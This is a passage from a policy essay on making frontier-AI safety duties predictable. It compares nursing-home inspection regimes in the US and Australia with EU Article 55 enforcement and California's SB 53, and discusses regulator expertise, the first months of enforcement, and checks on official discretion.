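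Inspectors also bent rules that made no sense in a particular case. In Chicago, one noticed that a man and a woman in adjoining rooms shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither resident could use it, and moving either would have caused distress. The inspector allowed the arrangement but warned the managers that a colleague might not. An Australian inspector would have asked only what was best for the residents, and two of them would probably have given the same answer.

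Consistent judgments can still be wrong, however, just as a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gives the same wrong measurement every time. Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe the Australian inspection process as good at revealing what shallow digging can reveal. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors didn't do this on their first visit, so they consistently missed the problem.

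John Braithwaite later developed a general theory of legal certainty in *Rules and Principles* (2002) and a companion paper, *Making tax law more certain*. In this theory, rules can give certainty where the subject is simple and stable. For complex and changing subjects, the tax paper proposes broad, binding principles, with detailed rules to help apply them. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle takes precedence. Frontier AI is clearly complex and changing. The EU's arrangement is similar to the one Braithwaite proposes, since Article 55 binds providers and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to satisfy it.

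The American rules grew so numerous because owners, consumer groups and legislators all wanted more precision. When a home got a bad rating that a similar home had escaped, its owners complained that the norm was vague. Consumer groups thought vague norms were unenforceable, and legislators thought they gave inspectors too much freedom. So officials split each broad norm into narrower ones, which were often just as vague, then split those again. Schuett and colleagues want AI regulation to become more specific over time, and regulators who follow that advice will face the same pressure to keep adding narrower rules.

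None of this counts against a compute threshold. Inspectors were inconsistent because they had hundreds of rules to choose from, whereas a threshold is a single rule that nobody can forget. The nursing-home research weakens the argument from determinacy about what developers must do, but has little bearing on the same argument about which developers the law covers.

### An experiment with instructions

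Experiments on individuals give more support to detailed instructions. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked people to edit a document under one of eight combinations of conditions. The instructions were either general or detailed, with or without a reference to good faith, and with or without monitoring and sanctions. The researchers expected that detail combined with monitoring would make people comply but would harm their performance and trust, and that detail combined with an appeal to good faith would produce better results.

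People with detailed instructions performed better than those with vague ones, at least on a task like editing, where they need guidance. This is consistent with the nursing-home findings, because following one set of instructions for one document is much easier than choosing among a thousand rules. It also suggests that the benefit of detail depends on what people already know. A start-up training its first large model may need to be told what a good safety test looks like, while a leading laboratory that invented the test may know better than the regulator when the test has stopped working.

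In the accounting experiment, by contrast, finance chiefs agreed more under the less precise norm, so the laboratory evidence is mixed. Neither experiment involved anything as unfamiliar as a dangerous AI model.

### From nursing homes to AI laboratories

The Australian norms depended on a shared understanding that takes time to build. About 93% of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on the norms. When 410 directors rated their own nursing homes shortly after an inspection, they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of ratings on average. Inspectors visited many homes and could compare them.

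AI regulators have far fewer cases to learn from, because a few companies make most of the models above the thresholds. In such a small industry, though, a regulator can talk to every company at length. It can also keep all the decisions in one office, as the EU does by leaving the enforcement of Article 55 to the Commission. The American states can't do this, because California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same duties but given their enforcement to different officials. Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought that Australian inspectors agreed well within a state but were seriously inconsistent between states.

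The larger difference is in what inspectors can observe. A nursing-home resident can say whether the food is good or the staff are rude, but nobody can tell an AI inspector whether a model would have helped with a biological attack. The inspector has to judge the quality of the developer's tests and safeguards instead. Two inspectors might well agree that a model is safe because both relied on the same weak test, so the Australian inspectors' tendency to investigate superficially could be fatal in AI.

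Regulators have little of the expertise needed to examine companies' practices closely. Schuett and colleagues accept this and call on governments to build up regulators' capacity urgently. But their plan relies on regulators to judge those practices from the start, and a regulator that knows too little to write a good rule may also fail to recognise a bad safety case.

Regulators also compete for staff with the companies they supervise. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out California's law, had 13 writers. By the time it came out in November 2026, one had joined the California office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers had joined OpenAI.

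A regulator could at least measure how consistent its own staff are by having two teams separately assess each developer's safety framework, then publishing how often they agree. Only about a dozen frameworks exist, so this would be much cheaper than the Australian study, which had to put an extra inspector into every home.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus delayed other parts of the AI Act but did not change that date. By December, the Office appeared to have announced no fines and no formal decision on what the article requires. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind. The Office may also be settling questions with providers in private, which would help those providers but leave others unsure how the article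 applies.

For now, most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice. The code is specific about some duties, such as how many days a provider has to report an incident. It is much less specific about the most important question, which is how much risk may remain when a model goes on sale. The Office can't yet build a record from older models either, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

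California has had longer to apply its law, but it also offers little evidence so far. SB 53's main duties have applied since January 2026, and the Attorney General does not appear to have penalised any company for breaking its own framework. *Trust but Verify* treats some basic questions as unresolved, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. In its best-known interpretation of the law so far, the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, but it did not clearly explain why.

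Developers could learn more from Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit over the break-in, because a court may have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate. But the parties could settle first, and a judgment could easily take years.

More information should appear in 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the state must begin publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents by 1 January, and the Attorney General will issue yearly reports on what whistleblowers disclose. Both will be anonymized, so developers will learn what kinds of incident have occurred but may not learn enough about any one case to tell whether their own precautions would have satisfied the state.

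Lawyers are meanwhile using existing guidance to fill the gap. National Law Review advises companies to align their frameworks with documents such as NIST AI 600-1, a risk-management guide, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. If courts accept such documents as evidence of reasonable practice, as Kierans and colleagues think they could, the duty will become more predictable, but models will become safer only if the documents describe practices that work.

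Independent verifiers have barely started work. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and California's plans for outside evaluators depend on bills that have not passed. The EU's code already calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but they test models and don't rule on what the law means. So far, codes and guidance have settled when developers must report and which topics they must cover, but not what level of safety is enough.

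### Discretion and politics

Sceptics say that a vague duty becomes predictable only after years of court cases, usually brought after somebody has been hurt. British experience partly supports them, because after half a century the Health and Safety Executive still complains that the courts have given little guidance. The Australian norms became consistent within a few years without court rulings, but the inspectors already knew what a well-run home looked like.

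The other worry is that officials will use their discretion for political ends. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns of selective enforcement by governments and of regulators who end up serving the largest technology companies. Dickinson also objects that formal regulations have become so slow and legally risky to write in the United States that agencies increasingly rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement, for which they are much less accountable. Guidance may tell companies what officials want, but officials can change it quickly and with little scrutiny, which weakens the case for relying on it to make AI duties predictable.

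Dickinson would rather leave AI to the general law of negligence, fraud and contract, which courts develop case by case, and so does not object to vague duties as such. Governments usually find it harder to direct judges than agency staff, which helps protect against political misuse. But courts mostly act after an injury, so relying on them worsens the problem raised in the first complaint.

Precise rules don't remove discretion either, because an official with a thousand rules can nearly always find one that an unpopular company has broken. Requiring officials to explain their decisions does limit it. When an Australian nursing home appealed, the inspectors had to give a review panel their worksheets, with the evidence for and against the home on each of the 31 norms. Early on, they also had to write a justification for every rating, and the reports often ran to more than 50 pages. From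 1990 they grouped the norms under seven objectives, which cut the reports to about ten pages.

An AI regulator could work in the same way, giving written reasons under a few headings and letting the developer appeal to someone outside the agency. Before publishing the reasons, it would have to remove trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. Other developers would see less of the evidence than the Australian panel did, but they could still check whether the regulator had asked the same questions of a company the government liked and one it didn't.
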